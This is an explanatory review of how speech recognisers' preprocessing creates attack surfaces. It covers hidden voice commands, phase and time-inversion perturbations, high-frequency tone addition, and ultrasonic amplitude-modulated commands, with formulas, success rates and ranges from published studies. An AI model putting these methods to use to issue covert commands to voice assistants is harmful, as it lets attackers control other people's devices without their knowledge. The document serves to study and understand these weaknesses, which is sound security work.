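# Audio preprocessing as an attack surface in speech recognition: down-sampling, noise reduction and low-pass filtering

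## What happens to a spoken command before the recogniser interprets it?

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text. Phones, smart speakers, cars, dictation programs and call-transcription services rely on it, and many also use speaker identification, a related technique that determines who is talking. Security researchers call both voice processing systems, a term that covers everything from the microphone to the model. The model is now nearly always a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

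Before a spoken command reaches the recognition model, circuits and programs filter the sound, measure it at intervals, discard some of the measurements, often remove noise, and condense the rest into a table of numbers. Filtering, resampling, noise reduction and speech detection are called preprocessing, and computing the table is called feature extraction. Engineers designed these steps to make recognition more accurate with less computation. As a side effect, a device works from a different signal than a person in the same room, and since the mid-2010s researchers have built attacks that exploit this difference.

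### From the air to the converter

A spoken command such as "turn off the lights" reaches a device as rapid changes in air pressure. The rate at which a pressure change repeats is its frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or repetitions per second. Speech contains many frequencies at once, and a spectrum shows the strength of each. Humans can hear frequencies from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz, or 20 kilohertz (kHz).

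A spoken command weakens with distance, bounces off the walls and mixes with background noise. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks and defences in speech recognition, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat the air between the person speaking and the microphone as the first component of the system because it changes what the microphone picks up.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017), a study of ultrasonic voice commands, describes the hardware that comes next. Most voice-controlled devices use a tiny silicon microphone in which a thin membrane sits beside a perforated plate. Air pressure flexes the membrane, which changes the capacitance between membrane and plate and produces a varying voltage. An amplifier strengthens this voltage. A low-pass filter then lets through frequencies below a chosen cut-off and weakens those above it. The cut-off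 is near the top of the human hearing range because people do not speak at ultrasonic frequencies. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of values, so all later processing is arithmetic on numbers.

In some devices, a chip can make the first reduction in sampling rate before the recogniser's software receives the signal. Many microphones now contain their own analogue-to-digital converter and output a stream of single bits, at up to 3.072 million a second according to Texas Instruments (2022). A further filter, in the audio chip or a separate signal processor, turns this stream into ordinary audio at 16,000 or 48,000 measurements a second.

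### Sample rate and the Nyquist frequency

The sample rate is the number of measurements kept per second. Capturing a tone takes more than two measurements per repetition, enough to catch both the rise and the fall, so a digital recording can represent without ambiguity only frequencies below half the sample rate. Engineers call this limit the Nyquist frequency. Zhang and colleagues give 44,100 samples a second as the typical rate of the converter in a voice-controlled device, which puts the limit at 22,050 Hz, a little above human hearing. At 48,000 samples a second the limit is 24,000 Hz, and at 16,000, the usual rate for speech models, it is 8,000 Hz.

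If a frequency above the limit reaches the sampling step, it reappears as a false lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. To prevent this, designers put a low-pass filter, called an anti-aliasing filter, before the converter and another before any later reduction in sampling rate. Real filters take effect gradually around their cut-off frequency, so sounds just above it still pass through, but weaker.

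Our kitchen device may record at 48,000 samples a second and feed a model that expects 16,000. Its software must then down-sample the recording by applying a digital low-pass filter with a cut-off near 8,000 Hz and keeping one sample in three. This removes the upper two thirds of the recorded frequency range.

The energy of the voice drops off rapidly above 5 to 6 kHz, and lower frequencies are enough for high intelligibility, according to *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies*, a 2014 study of speech and singing. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reports that the preprocessing filter usually has its cut-off at 8,000 Hz or higher, because most spoken content lies below that level and systems typically sample speech at 16,000 Hz. Down-sampling also reduces computation,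 and low-pass filtering removes some irrelevant noise.

The discarded band does contain some speech, though. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment in which listeners heard syllables with the middle of the spectrum removed. With only the sound below 800 Hz, they identified 44% of consonants. They identified 53% when the experimenter added back everything above 10 kHz, and 75% with everything above 8 kHz. The numbers are a rough guide at best, because the test used one female talker and three listeners, and nobody hears speech filtered this way in daily life. A recogniser that works at 16,000 samples a second could not have used any of the added sound that raised the listeners' score from 44% to 75%.

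### Noise reduction and speech detection

Software also commonly applies noise reduction to the command, which is meant to keep the voice and remove other sound, such as a running tap. Chen and colleagues mention two classical tools for this, the adaptive least-mean-square filter and the Wiener filter. Both estimate the noise and subtract or weaken it.

Voice activity detection identifies which stretches of audio contain speech, so later steps can skip silence. A simple detector compares the loudness of each stretch with a threshold. *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a developer guide for OpenAI's real-time voice models, describes an adjustable threshold between 0 and 1, with higher values requiring louder audio. The default mode splits the audio at periods of silence. A second mode estimates from the words whether the speaker has finished, so it waits longer after a sentence that trails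 off in "umm" than after a firm statement.

Published descriptions differ on the order of these steps. The survey *SoK* by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) puts speech detection first, followed by a low-pass filter. Chen and colleagues put noise reduction first, then speech detection, then the change of sample rate. They add a step called pre-emphasis, which boosts high frequencies because vowels have little energy there. They also warn that some systems lack some components. For instance, an online transcription service that accepts uploaded files has no microphone.

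Current products bear out the warning. OpenAI's real-time interface offers optional noise reduction, applied before speech detection and before the audio reaches the model. The interface accepts uncompressed audio only at 24,000 samples a second, which allows content up to 12,000 Hz. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules require phones running Android 17 to record for voice recognition at 44,100 or 48,000 samples a second, with noise reduction off by default. However, the project's documentation on audio effects includes a sample configuration that turns on echo cancellation and noise suppression for internet calls. Two applications on the same phone can therefore receive different versions of the same spoken words.

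The recognition model can also detect speech itself. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They trained it on audio with and without speech, and it outputs a special marker when it detects no speech. They said they wanted one model to perform the whole task, which would simplify the system around it.

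### From waveform to features

The command "turn off the lights" is now a row of numbers, 16,000 for each second of audio. Most recognisers convert these numbers into a description of which frequencies are present at each moment, using steps that imitate human hearing.

1. The software cuts the audio into short overlapping frames. Frames of 25 milliseconds that start every 10 milliseconds are common; at 16,000 samples a second each holds 400 samples.
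2. A Fourier transform converts each frame from a sequence of samples into a spectrum. For 400 samples it yields 201 distinct frequencies, spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz.
3. The transform gives two numbers, *a* and *b*, for each frequency. The software keeps the magnitude, √(*a*² + *b*²), which measures strength, and drops the phase, which records how the waves line up in time.
4. Overlapping triangular filters pool neighbouring frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies as the ear perceives them. A common formula is *m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700), where *f* is the frequency in hertz.
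5. A logarithm compresses the strength of each band, because perceived loudness also grows much more slowly than physical intensity.

On the mel scale, the range from 0 to 4,000 Hz covers about 2,146 units and the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 694, so roughly three quarters of the bands describe the lower half of the spectrum. With 80 bands and 100 frames a second, the model receives 8,000 numbers for each second of speech, compared with the 48,000 samples that a device may have recorded.

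Older systems also applied a discrete cosine transform, which produces mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Many of the attack papers describe this version. The transform was meant to remove correlations between neighbouring bands, which earlier statistical models handled poorly. Neural networks can handle correlated inputs, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that plain mel bands were becoming dominant.

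### How much of the chain survives in current models

Networks have absorbed many jobs that separate modules used to do, and one might expect the fixed filters to have gone the same way. Mostly they have not. The clearest recent account comes from Polezhaev, Anjum and Gormish (2026), in *SpectralBridge*. They worked with Audio Flamingo Next, an open audio-language model (a language model that answers questions about sound as well as text). When it receives audio at 32,000 samples a second, its standard preprocessing applies an anti-aliasing filter and then keeps every second sample:

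*x*_low[*m*] = (*x* ∗ *h*)[2*m*]

Here *x* is the original signal, *h* is the filter, and the star stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The software then computes log-mel features, an encoder network turns these into an internal representation, and a projector passes the result to the language model. Two recordings that differ only above 8 kHz therefore give the language model the same input, as Polezhaev and colleagues point out, so the model cannot recover the removed sound, however capable it is.

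The researchers also measured the effect of losing sound above 8 kHz. They made each pair of test clips from one recording, adding a target sound between 8 and 16 kHz, such as a bell or an insect, to one clip and a different sound of equal energy in the same band to the other. When asked whether the target was present, the standard model scored 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Further training on the lower band alone left the score at 51.2%. The researchers then shifted the upper band down into the range that the encoder accepts and supplied it as a second input, with some additional training, and the score rose to 69.7%. It fell to 49.7% when they replaced that second input with silence. This is strong evidence that the preprocessing, rather than a weakness in the language model, made the sounds undetectable.

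Dedicated recognisers have the same frequency ceiling. Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 samples a second, and Audio Flamingo Next uses the same input format because its encoder began as a copy of Whisper's. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, a recent open recogniser, also takes mel bands computed from audio at 16,000 samples a second. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an eightfold "downsampling" inside the model, which merges feature frames, reducing them from 100 a second to 12.5, and does not change the frequency range.

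Google's Gemma 4 12B has departed furthest from conventional preprocessing so far. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), its developers removed the 305-million-parameter audio encoder and feed raw samples to the language model through a single simple projection, with no Fourier transform or mel bands. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) confirms that all further processing takes place in the model's 48 ordinary layers.

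| Model | Samples per second | Highest frequency | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 16,000 | 8,000 Hz | 80 log-mel bands, 25 ms frames every 10 ms |
| Qwen3-ASR | 16,000 | 8,000 Hz | 128 log-mel bands, 25 ms frames every 10 ms |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 16,000 | 8,000 Hz | log-mel bands |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16,000 | 8,000 Hz | raw samples, 640 per 40 ms chunk |

Even the model that abandoned hand-designed features kept the sample rate, so any recording made at a higher rate must still be filtered and down-sampled. It is unclear whether other models will soon abandon those features too. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) found that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B learn to act as an audio encoder, but it also cites a high word error rate for the model (the number of word mistakes divided by the number of words in the correct text). The rate was 23.9%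 on GigaSpeech, a standard collection of recorded English, compared with 11.8% and 11.1% for the family's smaller 2B and 4B models.

### What attackers want, know and can reach

Adversarial audio is sound designed to make a voice processing system produce a wrong or attacker-chosen result. The attacker often starts with an ordinary recording and alters it, and this alteration is called the perturbation. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues distinguish between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, so "lock" may become "clock" or nonsense. A targeted attack must produce a particular result, such as "open", which is usually harder. In speaker identification, an untargeted attacker tries to be identified as anyone else, while a targeted attacker tries to be identified as a chosen person.

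Attackers generally also want people nearby not to notice the attack. Some attacks use inaudible sound. Others hide a small perturbation in normal-sounding music or speech. A hidden voice command is audible, but people hear it as noise while the machine transcribes it as a command.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, and can calculate how each small change in the sound would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, such as a transcript and sometimes the model's confidence in it, and must learn by trial and error. Each try may cost money or raise suspicion. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Abdullah and colleagues divide what an attacker might know into five areas: the task, preprocessing, feature extraction, the model and the decoding of its output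 into words. They list the algorithms and parameters for down-sampling, noise reduction and low-pass filtering under preprocessing.

Researchers usually apply labels such as "black-box" according to what the attacker knows about the neural network, so the attacker in a black-box attack can still be well informed about everything that comes before the network. The survey's table classes DolphinAttack as black-box, but Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who fully knows the target device's characteristics, having bought and examined the same model of device. In the 2019 hidden-voice study by Abdullah and colleagues, the attacker knows nothing about the neural network but has a good general knowledge of audio processing.

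An attacker who does not know the network can also build adversarial audio on a public model, the surrogate, and hope that it works on the hidden target too. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses this method, with full access to the surrogate and none to the target. Researchers have disagreed about whether such transfer works on speech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found in 2020 that audio optimised against one model almost never fooled another, even when the two had the same design and training data. Chen and colleagues then reported successful transfer from an open recogniser to a commercial Microsoft service, and attributed the earlier failures to target phrases that were too weakly present in the attack audio.

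The delivery method determines which processing steps an attack must pass through. Over-the-line delivery gives the system an audio file, which bypasses the microphone, amplifier, analogue filter and converter, so only software processes it. Over-the-air delivery plays the sound through a loudspeaker, so the room and the hardware at both ends distort it before any software processes it. Telephone networks add compression and packet loss. A perturbation that works as a file may therefore fail when played aloud in a room. Ultrasonic attacks, by contrast, exploit the microphone's circuitry, so they need the hardware that a file bypasses.

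## Why does discarding part of a sound create a weakness?

Two recordings that differ only above 8 kHz give Audio Flamingo Next the same input, however different they sound to a person. The same reasoning applies to any step that discards information. Write *P* for all the processing before the model, *f* for the model, and *x* and *x*′ for two sounds. Then:

if *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x*′), then *f*(*P*(*x*)) = *f*(*P*(*x*′))

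This holds for every possible *f*, so the model must return the same transcript for both sounds however it is trained. An attacker therefore looks for a pair in which *x* is a clear command and *x*′ sounds like noise to people.

Many pairs of different recordings become identical after preprocessing. When software filters a recording of 48,000 samples a second and keeps one sample in three, 16,000 remain. Both operations are linear, so their combined effect *P* on a recording *x* and an added sound *n* satisfies *P*(*x* + *n*) = *P*(*x*) + *P*(*n*). If *P*(*n*) = 0, an attacker can add *n* to any recording without changing the output. Because the output has 32,000 fewer samples per second than the input, there are at least 32,000 linearly independent choices of *n* for each second of audio.

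The match is often only approximate, because real filters let through a little of what they are meant to remove and an attacker rarely knows every setting. The two sounds are then no longer guaranteed to produce the same transcript. Whether they do depends on how sensitive the model is to the remaining difference, which has to be tested by experiment.

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in words. They argue that several recordings probably share the same features, and an attacker can search among them for one that people cannot interpret. They add that other preprocessing steps may also help the attacker. Pre-emphasis amplifies any high-frequency sound the attacker injects, and a speech detector's threshold indicates how loud an attack must be.

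Adversarial training, a common way to harden a neural network, adds attack examples to the training data. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues argue that it may not work here, because attack audio and ordinary speech end up as similar features. Training a model to reject attack audio could therefore make it worse at recognising ordinary speech.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Discarding part of a sound creates a weakness when what the machine keeps differs from what people hear. It is harmless if people would not have noticed the discarded part anyway. There are three kinds of mismatch.

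Preprocessing may discard sounds that a person can hear. An attacker can add a sound that distracts listeners but is removed before it reaches the model, or scramble details that listeners rely on but the model never receives. The equation above describes this situation.

The machine may also keep something that a person cannot notice, such as a faint perturbation under loud music. Then *P*(*x*) and *P*(*x*′) differ even though the two sounds seem identical to a listener. Many attacks that optimise a perturbation against a model work this way, often using psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible.

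Finally, a processing step may create a sound that was never in the room. Aliasing does this, and in the ultrasonic attack by Zhang and colleagues, the microphone circuits do it by turning an inaudible signal into an ordinary voice command.

### Commands rebuilt from features

Early research concentrated on sound that people hear but machines discard. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether a machine could recognize a command in a sound that people hear as noise. The title is a phrase that Google Now, then Google's voice assistant, often mistook for "OK Google".

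The researchers took a recorded command, computed its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and converted these back into sound. Computing the coefficients loses detail, so the reverse step has to fill the gaps with noise. The researchers increased this loss by adjusting the frame length, the step between frames, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. They were looking for a version with just enough detail for the recogniser to identify the command, but too little for a listener to understand it.

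Two of them listened to about 500 candidates each. They picked 105 to test on paid online listeners, then favoured the ones these listeners found hard to understand. Every final command worked on a Samsung phone about 30 cm from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the normal "OK Google" perfectly, while the typical transcript of the mangled version was completely wrong (one listener heard "cookie coo coo"). The gap was smaller for longer commands, which gave listeners more context. Selecting commands this way favoured the attack, but listeners could replay the audio and earned a bonus for correct answers, which worked against it.

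In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the attack on an updated Google recogniser. They placed two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers and played recorded background noise. They also counted how often people understood each command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, obfuscated | Listeners, normal | Listeners, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
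| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly succeeded with "OK Google" and clearly failed with "Call 911", where the obfuscation hindered the phones but not the people. The researchers had believed the obfuscated "Call 911" was unintelligible. They suggest that an attacker test candidate commands on several rounds of outside listeners, because someone who already knows the text is a poor judge of whether they are intelligible.

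Carlini and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open recogniser that reduces each frame of 410 samples to 13 coefficients. They first searched for new sounds with the same coefficients as a spoken command, but the results were no better than those of the black-box attack. This is an important limit on the many-to-one argument. The coefficients are modelled on human hearing, so a sound that preserves them also tends to keep much of what people need to understand the command.

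The improved attack exploited the model as well. Sphinx relies little on how long each speech sound lasts, whereas people rely on it heavily, so the researchers used about four frames per speech sound instead of the usual dozen or so. They also accepted any coefficients that led to the right sequence of speech sounds. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 trials over the air, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. Listeners understood 1 of 377 attack samples, compared with 74% of normal commands. However, the command used in the Sphinx trials took 32 hours to produce and was tailored to a particular loudspeaker.

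### Four perturbations and twelve systems

In their 2019 study of hidden voice commands, Abdullah and colleagues tried to get similar results in seconds, without knowing anything about the model. They used four simple perturbations, alone or in combination.

| Perturbation | What the attacker does | Why the machine should still understand |
|---|---|---|
| Time-domain inversion | Reverses the audio within very short windows | The magnitude of the spectrum stays similar |
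| Random phase generation | Replaces the phase with random values | Feature extraction drops the phase |
| High-frequency addition | Adds tones above the range that the system keeps | The low-pass filter removes them |
| Time scaling | Speeds up the command | Recognisers have to cope with fast speakers |

The software generated versions of each phrase with different settings, submitted them to a recogniser and kept those it transcribed correctly. The researchers then chose the worst-sounding of these. Finding a working sample took fewer than ten queries for the commercial services.

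The researchers tested seven commercial services and five recognisers they ran themselves. Ten of these twelve systems transcribed speech and two identified speakers. The phrases included "open the door" and "pay money" but no wake phrases such as "OK Google", because recognisers are especially sensitive to wake phrases and including them would have made the attack look stronger. They found at least one working sample for every phrase they tried on each system. The two speaker-identification services attributed the distorted audio to the original speaker every time.

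The researchers produced about 20,000 samples that the recognisers transcribed correctly. All of them are variants of a few short phrases, which makes the number less impressive. For the recognisers they ran themselves, the researchers distorted each word separately and joined the versions in every combination, so the count grew quickly.

A speech detector did not stop the attack either. The researchers ran a standard detector on 36 randomly chosen attack files, and it correctly located the speech in all of them.

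For the over-the-air trials, they played the most distorted working sample of each phrase through a loudspeaker, one foot from a microphone.

| System | Phrases transcribed over the air | Shortest reversal window |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Speech API | 4 of 4 | 3.36 ms |
| Google Speech API | 4 of 4 | 1.47 ms |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 | 1.00 ms |
| IBM Speech API | 3 of 4 | 2.42 ms |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 | 2.00 ms |
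| Kaldi-DNN | 4 of 4 | 1.00 ms, plus time scaling |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 | 1.94 ms |

That makes 35 of 39, with two qualifications. Kaldi-DNN failed on all of its original samples and succeeded only when the researchers switched to less distorted ones. The researchers also recorded the sound with a separate microphone and uploaded the recording as a file, so the sound passed through air and hardware but not through a smart speaker's own noise reduction or its check on whether to respond.

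Abdullah and colleagues overstate their results when they call the model "irrelevant" in the slides for their conference talk. Shorter windows distort the sound more, and the shortest window that worked varied more than threefold between systems. Some of this variation may come from differences in feature extraction, but Kaldi-DNN's failures suggest that the model matters too. The researchers suspect that Kaldi-DNN's training data contained too little noise.

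### Which step does each perturbation exploit?

Chen and colleagues classify the whole 2019 attack as a preprocessing attack, but their definition of preprocessing includes the Fourier transform and the mel features. Under the narrower definition used here, only high-frequency addition depends on preprocessing. Time scaling depends on the model's tolerance of fast speech, and the other two perturbations depend on feature extraction.

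Random phase generation exploits the step that keeps only the magnitude, √(*a*² + *b*²), for each frequency. Infinitely many pairs of *a* and *b* have the same magnitude, so an attacker can swap one pair for another. However, frames overlap, so a change that preserves the magnitudes in one set of frames generally alters them in frames that start at other moments. Abdullah and colleagues found this perturbation less successful than inversion, which they attributed to not knowing the settings of each system's transform.

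Time-domain inversion uses the related fact that playing a stretch of sound backwards changes its phases but not its magnitudes. A frame's magnitudes stay exactly the same only if the whole frame is reversed as one piece. In the trials, the reversed windows lasted one to a few milliseconds and a typical frame lasts 20 or more, so each frame contained several reversed pieces and its spectrum did change. The attack therefore worked only because an approximate match was enough for the recognisers. No sample with windows shorter than 1 ms worked on any system.

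### High-frequency addition

High-frequency addition is a clear example of the many-to-one argument. The attacker adds a steady tone *s* above 8,000 Hz to the command *x*. The filter is linear and removes almost all of *s*, so *P*(*x* + *s*) ≈ *P*(*x*), and the model receives nearly the same input as it would without the tone. People nearby hear both the command and the tone. The attacker needs to know only the approximate cut-off frequency. The tone must reach the filter, so the attacker has to use a loudspeaker or a file with more than 16,000 samples a second.

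There is good evidence for the half of this claim that concerns the machine. In tests by Polezhaev and colleagues, Audio Flamingo Next did no better than guessing on sounds between 8 and 16 kHz, so a tone in that range should not disrupt it, provided the filter works well.

The argument about human listeners is much weaker. Abdullah and colleagues write that a strong enough tone could mask the command. They also argue that people perceive high frequencies as louder, so listeners will attend to the tone, dismiss the whole sound as background noise, or turn the volume down until they can no longer hear the words. But masking is strongest between nearby frequencies, and *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a study of another attack on speech recognition, places most of speech between 300 and 3,000 Hz. A tone above 8,000 Hz is far above that range, so it may well be unpleasant, even painful,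 without making the words hard to follow.

The study does not settle the matter, because it offers little direct evidence on high-frequency addition, the only perturbation that directly exploits the low-pass filter. It gives no separate success rate for this perturbation. The over-the-air trials used inversion, with time scaling added for one system. The one example with high-frequency addition on the researchers' page of audio samples also uses inversion.

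### How did the researchers judge intelligibility?

Abdullah and colleagues did not test their samples on a panel of listeners. They objected that Carlini and colleagues' online study had not controlled for age, first language, hearing or equipment, and argued that another small study would produce only anecdotes. Instead, they cited established research on hearing, which suggests that people perceive broken, irregular sound as noise. They also compared spectra and noted that their audio had more energy at high frequencies than the samples from 2016. They narrowed the candidate samples by their settings and suggested choosing from the last ten or so by ear.

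The objections are reasonable if the aim is to measure intelligibility precisely, but less convincing as a reason not to test at all. Carlini and colleagues also had online listeners transcribe normal commands, so a poor headset or an unfamiliar accent would have affected both sets of results. General findings about hearing cannot establish that a particular distorted phrase is unintelligible, and the "call 911" result shows the risk of relying on researchers' own ears.

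Whether listeners understand the audio also depends on what they expect to hear. The page of audio samples omits the text of its main example because a listener who knows the words will understand the audio immediately. Someone who half expects a command may recognise it even if an unsuspecting bystander hears noise. These samples were plausibly hard to understand, but the study does not report how hard.

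### Later tests on commercial assistants

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2016 attack and three of the four perturbations from 2019 on newer commercial systems. The researchers uploaded ten samples of each kind to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also played the samples from half a metre away to five voice assistants: Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Bixby and Cortana. The table totals the results. Its intelligibility score comes from a program that compares distorted speech with the clean original, and higher scores mean clearer speech.

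| Attack | Intelligibility score | Uploaded files recognised | Recognised by assistants over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rebuilt from features (2016) | 0.57 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Time-domain inversion | 0.42 | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Random phase | 0.06 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Time scaling | not given | 17 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Inversion and time scaling | not given | 6 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

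The basic effect still occurred with uploaded files after several years of improvement in the models, but the assistants Siri and Bixby did not respond to any sample. Wang and colleagues suggest that the audio loses quality in the air and that assistants deliberately ignore noisy sound to avoid accidental activation. The test on assistants is probably a better guide to the practical danger than the 2019 result of 35 out of 39, because the sound had to pass through the whole device.

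The scores also suggest that audio is harder for systems to recognise when it is less intelligible to people. The random-phase audio was by far the least intelligible, and no system recognised it. The versions that the services recognised best were also clearer by this measure. Wang and colleagues reversed windows of 5 ms, which are longer than those in the 2019 trials and so distort the audio less. Their inversion results may therefore overstate how well the attack works. They describe high-frequency addition but report no results for it.

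Changes in recogniser design affect the four perturbations differently. *Beyond Lₚ clipping* (2021), a study of attacks that exploit the limits of hearing, reports that published attacks of this type fail against recognisers without hand-built feature extraction, because the attacks depend on that stage. Inversion and random phase should also fail against a network that reads raw samples, since it receives the phase. Abdullah and colleagues cite their successful attack on Mozilla DeepSpeech as evidence that the attack works without predefined signal processing. But they also describe DeepSpeech as reading spectrograms, which are tables of frequency strengths over time, so the audio had already been through a Fourier transform.

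High-frequency addition does not depend on any of this. Gemma 4 12B takes raw samples as input, but only 16,000 a second, so a tone above 8,000 Hz should still disappear before the audio reaches the model.

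## Why does a low-pass filter not stop ultrasonic commands?

Ultrasound is too high for people to hear. It also lies above the cut-off of the low-pass filter in front of a device's converter, so the filter should remove an ultrasonic command. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier researchers thought a device could not receive a voice above 20 kHz.

A low-pass filter removes the ultrasound, but only after the signal has passed through the microphone and amplifier, which distort it slightly. If the ultrasound has a suitable form, this distortion creates a copy of a spoken command at ordinary speech frequencies, and the filter lets the copy through. The DolphinAttack experiments showed that speech recognition systems can be attacked this way.

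### How distortion copies the command

An ideal microphone and amplifier would multiply the incoming signal by a constant and change nothing else. Real ones also add small amounts of the signal's square, cube and higher powers, a property that engineers call nonlinearity. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, note that the cube and higher powers are usually weak compared with the square, so two terms are enough for a good approximation:

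*s*_out = *As* + *Bs*²

Here *s* is the sound arriving at the microphone, *A* is the ordinary amplification, and *B*, a much smaller number, measures the distortion.

The first term keeps every frequency where it was, but the second creates new ones. If *s* contains two tones, squaring it multiplies them together, and a standard identity shows what comes out:

cos *a* cos *b* = ½ cos(*a* − *b*) + ½ cos(*a* + *b*)

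Multiplying two tones therefore produces two new tones, at the difference and the sum of their frequencies. In Song and Mittal's example, tones of 25 and 30 kHz produce a tone of 5 kHz. Nobody in the room hears it, because it arises inside the device.

To send a whole command, the attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. A steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, grows stronger and weaker in step with the voice. If *v* is the recorded command and *f*_c is the carrier's frequency, the transmitted sound is:

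*s* = (1 + *v*) cos(2π*f*_c*t*)

All of its energy lies near the carrier, so a high enough carrier keeps the whole signal out of hearing. Substituting *s* into the first equation, and using cos²*θ* = ½ + ½ cos 2*θ*, gives:

*s*_out = *A*(1 + *v*) cos(2π*f*_c*t*) + ½*B*(1 + *v*)² cos(4π*f*_c*t*) + ½*B*(1 + 2*v* + *v*²)

| Part of the output | Where it lies | What the low-pass filter does |
|---|---|---|
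| *A*(1 + *v*) cos(2π*f*_c*t*) | Around the carrier | Removes it |
| ½*B*(1 + *v*)² cos(4π*f*_c*t*) | Around twice the carrier | Removes it |
| ½*B* | Constant voltage, no sound | Passes it |
| *Bv* | Speech frequencies | Passes it |
| ½*Bv*² | From zero to twice the highest speech frequency | Passes most of it |

The term *Bv* is a weak copy of the command. The filter even helps the attacker, because it removes the strong ultrasonic terms and leaves only this copy. No later low-pass filter can remove the copy without removing real speech. Aliasing is a separate effect that happens at the converter, after the filter.

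Because the copy comes from the squared term, halving the ultrasound's amplitude at the microphone reduces the copy's amplitude to a quarter. An attacker therefore needs a strong source, a short distance or both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on two microphones of different types by modulating a 2,000 Hz tone onto an ultrasonic carrier. The tone appeared in the output of both. They then compared recordings of the word "Hey", using a standard measure of how much the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients differ from the original. Ordinary playback through a loudspeaker scored 3.1 and ultrasonic delivery scored 7.6. Recognisers typically cope with scores below 8, so the ultrasonic copy was usable but clearly worse than ordinary playback.

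### The two studies of 2017

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models, including phones, laptops, a watch, a smart speaker and a car, with seven speech recognition systems. They counted a command as recognised only if every word was correct. Their table records a failure for the iPhone 6 Plus, which responded only to the wake phrase, from 2 cm away, although they write that the systems interpreted the commands correctly on all the hardware.

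Half of the 16 models recognised commands only from 30 cm or less, but an Amazon Echo recognised one from 165 cm. Among devices running the same assistant, Siri, the maximum distance ranged from 4 cm on an iPhone 6s to 175 cm on an iPhone 4s. This suggests that the differences come from the microphone and its circuits rather than the recogniser, as the derivation would predict.

The researchers got these results under good conditions. They worked in a fairly quiet laboratory, pointed the device's microphone straight at the loudspeaker, and used whichever microphone on the device responded best. They also adjusted the signal for each model. When they played background noise around an Apple Watch, it recognised "turn on airplane mode" every time at office levels, 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels. "Hey Siri", which is shorter, still worked 90% of the time in street noise.

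Some assistants respond only to their owner's voice, which gives partial protection. The researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others. All 89 could give it a command once it was awake, but only 35 could wake it.

Song and Mittal tested fewer devices but counted repeated attempts. In a closed meeting room, an Android phone three metres away carried out 50 of 50 commands, and an Amazon Echo two metres away carried out 40 of 50. They attribute the Echo's lower sensitivity to the plastic covering its microphone. When they raised the loudspeaker's power by a factor of about 2.5, the range grew from 2.2 to 3.5 metres for the phone and from 1.5 to 2.4 metres for the Echo.

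This second attack may not have been fully inaudible. Loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so a powerful one produces an audible copy of the command. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, say that Song and Mittal's attack reached its longer range by becoming partly audible. They confirmed this kind of leak in their own building, where five volunteers walked to marked spots and rated how loud the leak from an ultrasonic loudspeaker sounded.

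### Longer range and ordinary loudspeakers

Sending an ultrasonic command farther makes its leakage easier to hear. Roy and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the command among many small loudspeakers, which kept the total leakage below the threshold of hearing. They sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to smartphones, with other sounds playing in the room. The Echo responded to half of the wake words at 24 feet (7.3 metres).

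The attack also worked from outside a house with open windows, but it failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues suspected that more power might overcome this, though they did not know whether such strong ultrasound would become audible through distortion in the ear. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) cites a later attack that reached 19.8 metres, but with equipment too bulky to carry.

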